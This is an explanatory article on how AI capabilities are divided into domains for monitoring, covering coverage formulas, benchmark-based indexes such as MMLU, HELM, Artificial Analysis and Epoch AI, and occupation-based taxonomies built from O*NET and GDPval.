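# Ways of dividing AI capabilities into domains for monitoring

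## What a capability taxonomy is and how coverage is counted

A capability taxonomy is a list that divides what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do into *capability domains*, named groups of abilities that people test and track separately. Language, mathematics and computer programming are common domains, and some lists also include planning, moral reasoning or cyberattack. Research institutes, AI developers and governments use these lists to decide which tests to run. The *coverage* of a list is the share of its domains that those tests reach.

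AI systems don't improve at everything together, so one overall score, though simpler, is not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes current capabilities as "jagged". In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, while models still often failed to count the objects in a picture. The report also cites a study of everyday cultural knowledge in which models got 79% of the answers right when the questions concerned the United States, but just 12% when they concerned Ethiopia. A new model may close any one of these gaps within months, but an average can hide whatever gaps exist at the time. A system that scores 95% in nine domains and 5% in a tenth has the same 86% average as a system that scores 86% in all ten.

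*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a problem for users too, because a model can be very good on average and still have "holes" that are hard to locate in advance. It cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

A monitor therefore needs a list of capabilities, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities". Policymakers so have to rely on scattered benchmarks and on reviews that describe a fast-changing field at a single point in time.

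### Where the lists come from

People who need a list of domains have mostly taken it from one of four sources. The quickest to use is existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). Someone groups them and calls each group a domain. Such a list fits the data very well because a domain nobody has tested cannot appear on it.

Taxonomies can also be based on human work. They usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, but they can also start from job advertisements. In *Building a Custom Taxonomy of AI Skills and Tasks*, Meisenbacher and Norlander (2026) used software to cluster the sentences that mentioned AI skills in 32 million US job postings.

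Psychologists have developed lists of human abilities, including Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy they derived from patterns in test scores. These lists need some adapting for software. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) took 14 domains for language models from cognitive science. They left out fine motor control, which has no counterpart in a language model's behavior, and added cultural competence because people in many cultures use the models.

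The last source of categories is feared harms. People start with the harms and work back to the abilities behind them, which is how AI developers arrive at threat categories such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Such a list leaves out abilities that threaten nobody, however fast they improve.

### Capabilities, tasks and propensities

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the *capability* to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A *task* is narrower because it is one specification of a problem, with a given range of inputs and permitted answers or actions. For example, multiplication is a capability, and a set of fifty multiplication questions with four answer choices each is a task.

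People cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from whether systems succeed or fail at tasks. Carro and colleagues distinguish competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it, so a failure does not prove that the capability is missing. A failure also does not show which capability is at fault. Fang and colleagues note that a model may get a reasoning question wrong because it reasons badly, has limited memory or attention, or coordinates these abilities poorly.

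An *instrument* is whatever yields evidence about a domain: a benchmark, some other test, or a panel of expert raters. The instrument and the domain need separate names because an instrument's results can change when the capability does not. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites audits in which faulty questions or incidental wording caused such changes.

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. The difference is also mathematical, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, spell it out. Test theory commonly gives the probability of success on a question as

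P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so they multiply the rising curve by a falling one:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is likely when θ lies between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂, and the factor A scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the $10, but neither mistake is an error in arithmetic.

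Propensities need a separate list. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28, including risk aversion, conscientiousness, altruism and the need for power. A capability taxonomy can have complete coverage without including any of them, but *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* counts a record without them as incomplete.

### Partitions, overlaps and granularity

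National statistics offices have long classified jobs, goods and industries, and their rules are strict. The UN Statistics Division (2020) uses a definition that requires the categories at each level to be "mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive", so every item belongs to exactly one category. Such a division is called a *partition*, and its practical merit is that the shares add up to 100%.

Capabilities usually overlap. Booking a trip by email, for example, takes reading, planning and writing. Many lists are therefore *overlapping taxonomies*, in which one item may carry several labels. Fang and colleagues say they do not intend their 14 domains as a partition. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that work in business software, has 36 capability tags. Of its 555 tasks, 133 (24%) carry more than one tag, so the task counts for all the tags add up to more than 555.

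*Granularity* is how finely a taxonomy divides its subject. A taxonomy often has several levels. *CRM-Agent-Bench* groups its 36 tags into nine domains, while Fang and colleagues break their 14 domains into 91 subskills. A report on either taxonomy could count coverage using the short list or the long one, and the two figures would probably differ.

### Counting coverage

The plain formula gives every category the same importance:

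coverage = categories reached ÷ all categories

A category counts as reached when at least one instrument tests some part of it. *Weighted coverage* gives each category a fixed weight instead, such as its share of total employment. The weights add up to 100%, and

weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the categories reached

If a list has four equally weighted categories and two of them are tested, both formulas give 50%. An editor might then split each tested category into three parts, making eight categories in total, without changing any tests. The tests may turn out to reach all six new parts or only some of them. In the weighted formula, each original category keeps its 25%, and each new part gets a third of that, about 8.3%.

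| The list after the split | Categories reached | Plain coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Tested categories split; tests reach all six parts | 6 of 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Tested categories split; tests reach two parts of each | 4 of 8 | 50% | 33.3% |
| Tested categories split; tests reach one part of each | 2 of 8 | 25% | 16.7% |
| Untested categories split into three instead | 2 of 8 | 25% | 50% |

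The plain count ranges from 25% to 75%, although the tests stay the same. Weighted coverage never exceeds its starting value of 50%, and splitting a category cannot raise it in any list. Before the split, a category that the tests reach counts for its whole weight. After the split, only the parts that the tests reach count, and their weights cannot add up to more than the whole. A category that the tests don't reach adds nothing before or after the split, because a test that reached one of its parts would already have reached the category.

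Splitting a category can raise or lower coverage under the plain count. Suppose the tests reach m of n categories, and someone splits a reached category into k parts, of which the tests reach r. Coverage then changes from m/n to (m − 1 + r)/(n − 1 + k). It rises if (r − 1)/(k − 1) is greater than m/n and falls if that ratio is smaller. An editor can therefore raise the figure by splitting areas that are thoroughly tested, or lower it by splitting neglected ones. This can happen unintentionally, since people naturally draw the finest distinctions in the subjects they know best.

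The guarantee for weighted coverage depends on the weights staying fixed. If the editor gives all eight categories 12.5% each, the weighted figure equals the plain count. Employment figures are an obvious source of weights for occupations, but it is hard to see an equivalent for memory or biological weapons. An activity that belongs to two categories also counts twice unless someone divides its weight between them.

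Even a well-weighted coverage figure counts a category as fully covered if it has a single question. *Depth* is how much of a covered category the instruments test, and it can be low even where coverage is high. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) audited benchmarks against a list of 13 capabilities from EU policy on AI and found no questions for three of them. The other ten give 77% coverage, but the audit describes seven of these as having only a token number of questions. The capability concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 17 questions, while the ability to process several kinds of input, such as text and images, had 9,502.

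Even a very fine list has this problem. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) took its categories from inside a model, using a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. Ten benchmarks together missed only 314 of the tens of thousands of concepts. Plain coverage was therefore about 99%, which is presumably so high because one question can involve many concepts. But the amount of testing per concept was very uneven, and concepts related to the AI's reflection on itself were among the least tested.

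### What makes a good taxonomy, and why the criteria conflict

A good taxonomy covers every significant part of its subject, in enough detail that an untested part of a category shows up as a gap. It is balanced, so that one branch doesn't have forty entries while another of similar importance has two. Its boundaries are clear enough that two people would put the same item in the same category. It is also stable over time, because a trend means little if the category changed partway through.

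No list does well on all of these. Meisenbacher and Norlander built 12 taxonomies from their job postings and had a language model grade each one from 1 to 5. The grades ranged from 3.6 to 4.0 for coverage of the subject, from 1.1 to 1.9 for lack of overlap, and from 2.0 to 2.1 for balance. The exact grades are not very reliable because they come from a single small model, but coverage was graded higher than the other two in all 12 cases. This is to be expected, since a list gets broader by adding entries, and each new entry borders on several old ones.

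Distinctions borrowed from human psychology may not apply to machines. Romero and colleagues separate the need for power (a drive to have personal impact or control) from power as a value (treating status and control as desirable ends), because psychologists treat the two as distinct in people. They say it is still an open question whether the distinction means anything in a machine. Merging the two would make the list cleaner, but it would disconnect the terms from the research on people that gave them their meaning.

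When AI systems learn to do something new, it becomes harder to keep a taxonomy both stable and broad. Suppose a list has ten categories and tests cover eight of them, so coverage is 80%. Adding two untested categories lowers coverage to 67%, even though no test has been withdrawn. If the list stays the same, the figure remains comparable from year to year but reflects less and less of what AI can do. Freezing the list is sensible for a single comparison, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* fixes its tasks before any model runs so that all systems face the same workload. Monitoring over several years has no equally simple solution. Official statisticians face the same tradeoff. Guidance from the UN Statistics Division (2022) calls for exhaustive categories but allows compromises for feasibility, statistical balance and comparability with international standards.

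### The four choices behind a coverage figure

Every coverage figure depends on four choices: the reference list, the level of detail, the weights, and the rule for assigning items to categories. Published figures often come without stated weights, which in practice means the weights are equal. The assignment rule is the easiest to overlook because it tends to be in an annotation guide that few readers open.

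Measured coverage can depend entirely on whether implicit tests count. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) checked 64 benchmarks, for systems ranging from computer-using agents to robots, against five capabilities, including planning. It labeled each capability in each benchmark as explicitly tested, implicitly tested or not evaluated. In one family of 23 benchmarks, none tested planning explicitly and 16 (70%) tested it implicitly. Across all 64, a strict rule that counts only explicit tests finds planning in 7 benchmarks (11%), while a lenient rule that also counts implicit tests finds it in 39 (61%). Both rules are defensible. A robot that tidies a room has surely planned something, but if it fails, the score does not show whether a bad plan caused the failure.

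The counting rule can even reverse which of two taxonomies scores higher. Meisenbacher and Norlander scored their taxonomies from 0 to 1 on how well they picked out the AI-related sentences in job postings they had set aside, rather than by the share of categories covered. A sentence counted as a match if its similarity in meaning to at least one entry passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a taxonomy built from expanded and lightly filtered text scored 0.475, and one built from a smaller, strictly filtered set scored 0.456. At 0.6, the first scored 0.316 and the second scored 0.663.

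## Benchmark categories: domains defined by the tests that exist

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced an early and influential list of domains built from test questions. Its multiple-choice test, usually called MMLU, has 57 tasks from the humanities, the social sciences, the hard sciences and other subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources.

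Those sources shaped the list. Psychology appears twice, at high-school level with questions like those in the Advanced Placement exam, and at professional level with practice questions for a licensing exam. A subject without free practice questions would have been much harder to include, however important it was. The choice of 57 subjects has no theory behind it either, although the paper points out that an older AI benchmark has the same number of Atari games. Researchers have continued to use MMLU's questions, including in the audit of benchmarks against the EU's list of capabilities.

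*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, set out what one might want to test before choosing tests to cover part of that space. A *scenario* in HELM combines a task, a domain and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. HELM crossed the scenarios with *metrics*, the qualities to measure, such as accuracy. The core version had 16 scenarios and seven categories of metrics, which makes a grid of 112 cells.

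HELM doesn't test every scenario in its taxonomy, and a section of the paper names the missing evaluations that the researchers think should come first. The taxonomy makes these gaps visible, whereas MMLU's list of subjects doesn't show which subjects are missing. But it can only show gaps along the dimensions it includes, and the researchers expected to revise it as the technology changed.

### The Artificial Analysis index

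Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also bases its categories on existing tests. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, the company groups them into four categories, each worth a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | Contents | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from four simulated business projects | 15% |
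| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in business software | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 command-line tasks in five scientific fields | 15% |
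| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning | 10% |

Each category has only two or three benchmarks. "Science" consists of 70 command-line tasks, which count for 60% of its score, and 40 physics problems. "General" includes AA-Omniscience, and a third of that benchmark's weight goes to not making up answers. Whether a model guesses or admits that it doesn't know is closer to a propensity than a capability.

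The index mostly tests models on English text. Artificial Analysis tests vision, speech and other languages separately, so a model could become far better at understanding speech without its index score rising. The company files many of these extra tests under the same four headings, which it uses loosely. "General" includes instruction following, multiple-choice questions in 16 languages and questions about images, and "Science" includes a test of replies to health questions.

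### How "General" changed while its name stayed the same

Artificial Analysis released version 4.3 of the index in September 2026 and version 5.0 in October. In version 4.3, "General" made up 30% of the index, and half of that came from GDP.pdf and AA-LCR, two tests of reasoning over long documents. Version 5.0 moved GDP.pdf to "Knowledge Work" and dropped AA-LCR. It also removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that had counted as "Scientific Reasoning", and added HLE-Diamond under "General".

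| Test | Share of "General" in version 4.3 | Share of "General" in version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 50% | 60% |
| GDP.pdf | 33% | 0% |
| AA-LCR | 17% | 0% |
| HLE-Diamond | 0% | 40% |

Suppose a model scores 50 on AA-Omniscience, 80 on both long-document tests and 20 on HLE-Diamond. Its "General" score is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65 under the old version and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 under the new one. Anyone who plotted "General" over time without checking the version would see a 27-point drop, even though the model hadn't changed.

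In that release, the company did rename "Agents" to "Knowledge Work" and "Scientific Reasoning" to "Science". "Coding" kept its name, but its content changed too. Half of it used to be SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 60% of it is now tasks that involve changing open-source software.

The weights also changed three times in ten months. "General" counted for 25% of the index in January 2026, 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October. Weighted coverage relies on fixed weights, which this index doesn't have.

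Tests often leave the index because models have mastered them. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason. Harder replacements then push scores down. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, a score of 60 on version 4.1 in June and 50 on version 4.3 in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) had also changed the models that grade some answers but found that this moved most scores by less than a point, so the new tests probably account for most of the drop.

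With each replacement, the categories drift toward tasks that current models do poorly. This keeps the index useful for telling the best models apart, but makes it less useful as a record of what AI can do, because a skill disappears from the list soon after models acquire it. If a later model lost that skill, the index wouldn't show it.

### Epoch AI's collection

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses many more tests. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59, which Epoch combines into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for each of 264 models. The list has no version number because Epoch generates it from the index's current settings, but it includes a benchmark from July 2026. Epoch still gives the number as 41 in its overview of the index, presumably because it has added benchmarks since writing it.

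Epoch groups the 59 benchmarks by who produced the scores. It runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on AI developers' reports for the other 14. This grouping helps a reader judge how far to trust a score, but it doesn't sort the benchmarks by capability.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It also weighs practical considerations. Its public collection began with GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems, which it says were convenient to run, unsaturated and popular with researchers. The index requires every score to lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head comparison, such as WebDev Arena, where models compete at building web pages. The required score format therefore affects which abilities the index covers. Artificial Analysis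 instead converts such ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which applies the formula for ability from test theory but treats each benchmark as a single question. Epoch first uses the whole collection of benchmarks to estimate how difficult each one is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then holds these values fixed and estimates each model's capability again using only the benchmarks in one domain. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected for a model with a general score of 160.

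These domain scores can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level. But the method makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which seriously limits the scores' use for monitoring progress by domain. They can't show, for example, whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

### What 445 benchmarks set out to measure

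A category's meaning also depends on what the makers of its benchmarks meant by words such as "reasoning". Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Measuring what Matters*, a literature review that started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles.

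A language model screened these articles and passed 522 to a team of 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark of what language models can do and reported results on it. They excluded articles about speed or energy use, and articles whose benchmarks needed audio or video.

For each article, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims based on the results. In the GSM8K benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the results involve a fair amount of judgment.

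Of the benchmarks, 18.5% measured reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation. Roughly seven in ten measured a general capability rather than one specific application. These percentages reflect what researchers chose to test and what conferences accepted, not how much of what AI systems do is reasoning or how much attention reasoning deserves.

Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves about 41% of articles with a definition that was both explicit and widely agreed. The reviewers also recorded 253 cases in which a benchmark was said to measure only part of what the definition covered, and 196 in which it was said to measure all of it.

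This makes it hard to tell which domain a benchmark belongs to. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon being tested was a composite of several abilities. The makers of GSM8K attribute its difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic, so an editor could reasonably file it under language, reasoning or mathematics. Two tests filed under "reasoning" may measure largely different abilities.

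Many benchmarks, 42.6%, reused data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. MMLU's method of working from whatever questions are available is therefore still common, and a list of domains built on such benchmarks is shaped by which questions were available.

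The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist journals, and it stops in 2024. Tests of AI agents have multiplied since then, so the shares would probably be different today.

### Why such a list always looks complete

When a list of domains is built from existing tests, every domain on it has a test, so plain coverage is always 100%. Artificial Analysis covers four of its four categories, and if it deleted "Science", it would cover three of three. MMLU covers 57 of 57 subjects. HELM can score below 100% because it described the space of domains before choosing the tests.

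A list of benchmarks doesn't show which domains are missing from it, so people notice a gap only when they try to measure something the list doesn't cover. When Epoch wanted to score models on cybersecurity, it found almost no benchmarks for that domain in its general collection and had to add 34, more than half as many as the entire general index contains.

Another gap came to light in the same way in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience. Early results suggested that they struggle to, and this ability was just as important before the announcement. Epoch AI has also reversed the usual order by listing nine big questions that benchmarks could help answer. One is whether AI can do AI research, and Epoch argues that a comprehensive set of benchmarks for this would be a leading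 indicator of runaway progress. Starting with a question makes it possible to check how much of the answer today's tests provide.

Comparing two lists of benchmark categories reveals disagreements but gives no way to settle them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Humanity's Last Exam under "General Reasoning", while Artificial Analysis used to count it as "Scientific Reasoning". Stanford also has separate headings for finance and law, and Artificial Analysis has neither among its four categories.

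Artificial Analysis combines its benchmark scores into *capability indexes* for fields such as law, finance and medicine, and sets the weights using a taxonomy of work activities similar to O\*NET. The weights come from outside the tests, but the tests themselves are much the same. HLE-Diamond is used as a measure of statutory interpretation in the legal index, clinical reasoning in the medical one and design trade-offs in the engineering one. Work that lawyers do but no benchmark measures can't receive a weight. Comparing agent benchmarks directly with occupations shows more clearly what is missing.

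Missing tests may matter little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI sorted a small set of its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared how they ranked the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the categories make so little difference, a model's score in an untested domain might be easy to guess from its other scores.

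But this only partly answers the objection. Epoch warns that some of the benchmarks include models released years apart, which raises the correlations because newer models beat much older ones on almost anything. The figures also cover only tests that somebody had already built and collected. And a rank correlation ignores the level of the scores. Suppose three models score 93%, 95% and 97% on one test and 3%, 5% and 7% on another. The rank correlation is perfect, but someone who ran only the first test would not learn that the models fail nearly everything on the second.

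### The case for using them anyway

Despite these faults, benchmark categories have practical advantages over more principled lists. They are cheap to use because the tests already exist and software can run most of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that running version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index cost $2,322 for GPT-5.2, then the leading model, and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A panel of experts would struggle to assess a model across four areas for that money.

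They also make models comparable. Epoch AI runs the same benchmarks on a wide range of old and new models, and can often add results on the day a model comes out. Category scores show differences that a total hides. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language-model designs, calculated that it scores 40.6 for "Knowledge Work" and only 13.0 for "Science". A company choosing a model for office work would want to know that, although the "Science" category contains only 110 problems.

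Lastly, the people who run these lists can revise them quickly as models improve, which would not be possible with a list that took years to agree on. Artificial Analysis published nine versions of its index, including minor ones, between January and November 2026. When models improved quickly in late summer, it brought forward changes it had planned for version 5.

Quick revision makes scores harder to compare, though. On November 2, 2026, Raschka's gallery had 87 models with pages on the Artificial Analysis site, but only 15 of them had a total for version 5.0, so he keeps the scores from the two versions separate. Epoch avoids this split by keeping old benchmarks in its index and using models tested on both old and new ones to put them all on one scale. An easy test from 2021 and a very hard one from 2026 can then contribute to the same score. As a result, a model's score may shift slightly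 when new data comes in, even if nobody has retested it.

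## Occupational tasks: O*NET, GDPval and 43 agent benchmarks

Unlike a list built from benchmarks, a list of occupations can include categories that no AI test covers. Researchers who study AI and work usually take their list from O\*NET. *AI Impact Review*, which the O\*NET program published, found that an "extensive amount" of the research it covered used the database.

### How O\*NET divides work

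O\*NET has two hierarchies. The first sorts jobs, and *US O\*NET-SOC Occupation taxonomy (O\*NET)*, a guide from the labor-market data company Lightcast, gives the number of entries at each level.

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Job families (officially "major groups") | 23 |
| Minor groups | 98 |
| Broad occupations | 459 |
| Occupations in the federal classification | 867 |
| O\*NET occupations | 1,016 |

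O\*NET lists *task statements* under occupations, which are one-line descriptions of what people in a job do. For example, accountants, in the Business and Financial Operations family, prepare adjusting journal entries. O\*NET's *Task Statements* had 18,838 rows in the August 2026 release, or about 20 for each of the 923 occupations, out of 1,016, on which the program collects data.

The second hierarchy sorts what people do regardless of their job. O\*NET's *Competency Frameworks* link tasks to detailed work activities, which are grouped into intermediate and then generalized activities. There are 41 generalized activities, including getting information and working with computers. Each occupation belongs to exactly one job family in the first hierarchy, but many occupations can share an activity, and almost every job involves getting information.

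Occupational analysts supplied O\*NET's first entries, according to QualityInfo's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. Workers have since updated them by answering questionnaires about their own jobs, including how relevant, important and frequent each task is. When an occupation is very small or new, the program asks experts instead. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement B* requires an expert to have at least a year's work in the occupation, five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some experience with the job in the past six months. Analysts rate the abilities and skills each job needs by reading the task and activity information from workers, so a gap in the task list is likely to carry over into the ability ratings.

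O\*NET keeps a task on its list only if enough surveyed workers say it is part of their job. Release 29.0 raised the minimum for this percentage, called the relevance rating, from 10% to 25%, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations whose ratings were already due for an update. A coverage figure based on task statements could therefore change between releases even if the tests and the work stayed the same.

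Each task statement carries the date of its last update. These dates are worth checking because the program's summary figures make the data look newer than it is. O\*NET counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but the December 2025 release reached all 923 by using machine learning to revise which occupations it lists as related to each other. Task ratings change more slowly. O\*NET's *What's New?* reports new ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026, compared with 80 in release 29.0. At one such round a year, covering all the occupations would take four and a half years at the faster pace and more than eleven at the slower one. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement A* reports that 738 of the 853 occupations with published data had gone through more than one update, leaving 115 that hadn't.

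### How GDPval chooses its tasks

OpenAI used O\*NET to build GDPval, a test of whether AI models can do professional work. The company started with the whole US economy and narrowed it down to 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025).

GDPval's selection starts with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Together they make up about 76% of GDP. Agriculture, construction, transportation and education are not among them.

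Next they assigned each of 831 occupations to the sector that employs the most people in it. An occupation spread over many sectors therefore counts in only one, which produces some odd results. Private detectives, for example, ended up in retail trade.

The third step removed occupations that are not mainly digital. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled every task of every occupation as digital or non-digital. Patwardhan and colleagues then weighted the tasks using O\*NET's ratings, each divided by its maximum:

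task score = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

digital share = scores of the digital tasks ÷ scores of all tasks

An occupation passed if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task score. Suppose a job has two digital tasks that score 0.6 each and one physical task that scores 0.9. Two thirds of its tasks are digital, but their share of the score is 1.2 ÷ 2.1 = 57%, so the job fails and its digital tasks are excluded too. Registered nurses passed, which suggests that the criteria for labeling a task digital were loose.

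O\*NET had no task ratings for 32 occupations, so the researchers weighted each of these occupations' tasks by how often it appeared in the list. Software developers were among the 32, although they have the third-highest total wages of any occupation in GDPval.

The fourth step kept the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail trade had only four, which makes 44 in all. Because this step ranked occupations only within their sector, the total wages needed to qualify varied widely. Concierges qualified in real estate with $1.8 billion, while the fifth-ranked occupation in professional services, project management specialists, had $109 billion.

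Finally, people from these occupations wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product. At least three people reviewed each task. This step excluded physical work and anything that depends on talking to other people, extensive tacit knowledge, personal data or proprietary software. GDPval therefore omits a substantial part of the work in occupations like nursing and sales.

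The full GDPval set has 30 tasks per occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in total, as an open "gold" subset. By OpenAI's count, the gold tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities (63%) but only 208 of 1,470 task statements (14%). The 1,470 are presumably the statements for the chosen occupations, because all of O\*NET has nearly 13 times as many.

GDPval also gives models more help than a job would. Its requests spell out the context, and models answer once, without asking questions. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. It struggled to work out the missing context, which people regularly have to do at work.

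### Mapping 43 benchmarks onto jobs

GDPval's developers chose occupations first and then wrote tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) starts with 43 existing benchmarks and matches each of their 72,342 tasks to its place in O\*NET. All 43 benchmarks test AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser and respond to what happens. Each benchmark also had to include at least some tasks that resemble real work. The tasks range from online shopping and travel planning to software repair, and include GDPval's 220 open tasks.

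Wang and colleagues built two trees. The *domain tree* has 23 job families at the top, then 743 occupations and 5,806 task statements that involve computer use. The *skill tree* has four broad categories (information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output), which divide into nine groups and then into the 41 generalized work activities. "Skill" here means an activity. O\*NET has separate lists of skills, but they found these too abstract to match with what agents do.

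GPT-5 matched each benchmark task to the tree. It received the task's wording and a flattened list of the tree, and named every path that applied. A path runs from top to bottom, for example from a job family through an occupation to a task statement. A benchmark task could match several paths, so the job families don't partition benchmark tasks the way they partition occupations.

The model processed 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) account for more than two thirds of the total, and many of their tasks are nearly alike. The researchers therefore drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. They sampled 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks. The stopping point and coverage were stable when they reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times, but this doesn't rule out that some unsampled task would have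 reached a new category.

GPT-5 found a valid place for 91.2% of the tasks in the domain tree and 95.5% in the skill tree. People reviewed a sample of its choices, but the paper has two different accounts of the review. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%, respectively. In both accounts, people mostly accepted the model's choices. However, the students judged paths that the model had already proposed, which probably produces more agreement than if they had chosen paths themselves.

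### Why the same tests cover 56.5% of domains and 85.4% of skills

Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a task usually belongs to one narrow occupational setting but draws on several general activities. For example, an agent that prepares a sales report works only within sales, but it has to get information, analyze it and work with computers. Many of O\*NET's activities also apply to both digital and physical work, so computer-based tests can cover them.

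Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of all paths in a tree that the tests reach. For the domain tree, that should mean thousands of paths ending in task statements. But 56.5% matches 13 of 23, and 85.4% matches 35 of 41. All 43 domain figures for the individual benchmarks are also multiples of 1/23, which suggests that the researchers counted job families instead of full paths.

Domain coverage is very probably the share of job families covered, not the share of task statements, though this is an inference because the appendix doesn't state the level. The Remote Labor Index has only nine tasks in the collection but a reported domain coverage of 21.7%. That would be about 1,260 of the 5,806 task statements, or 140 for each of the nine tasks, but only five of the 23 job families.

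Forty of the 43 skill figures appear to be percentages of the 41 activities. The other three, TravelPlanner's 44.4%, DeepPlanning's 33.3% and Behavior-1K's 22.2%, are not multiples of 1/41, but they match four, three and two of the nine groups one level up. If these three are percentages of the nine groups, they are not comparable with the other 40.

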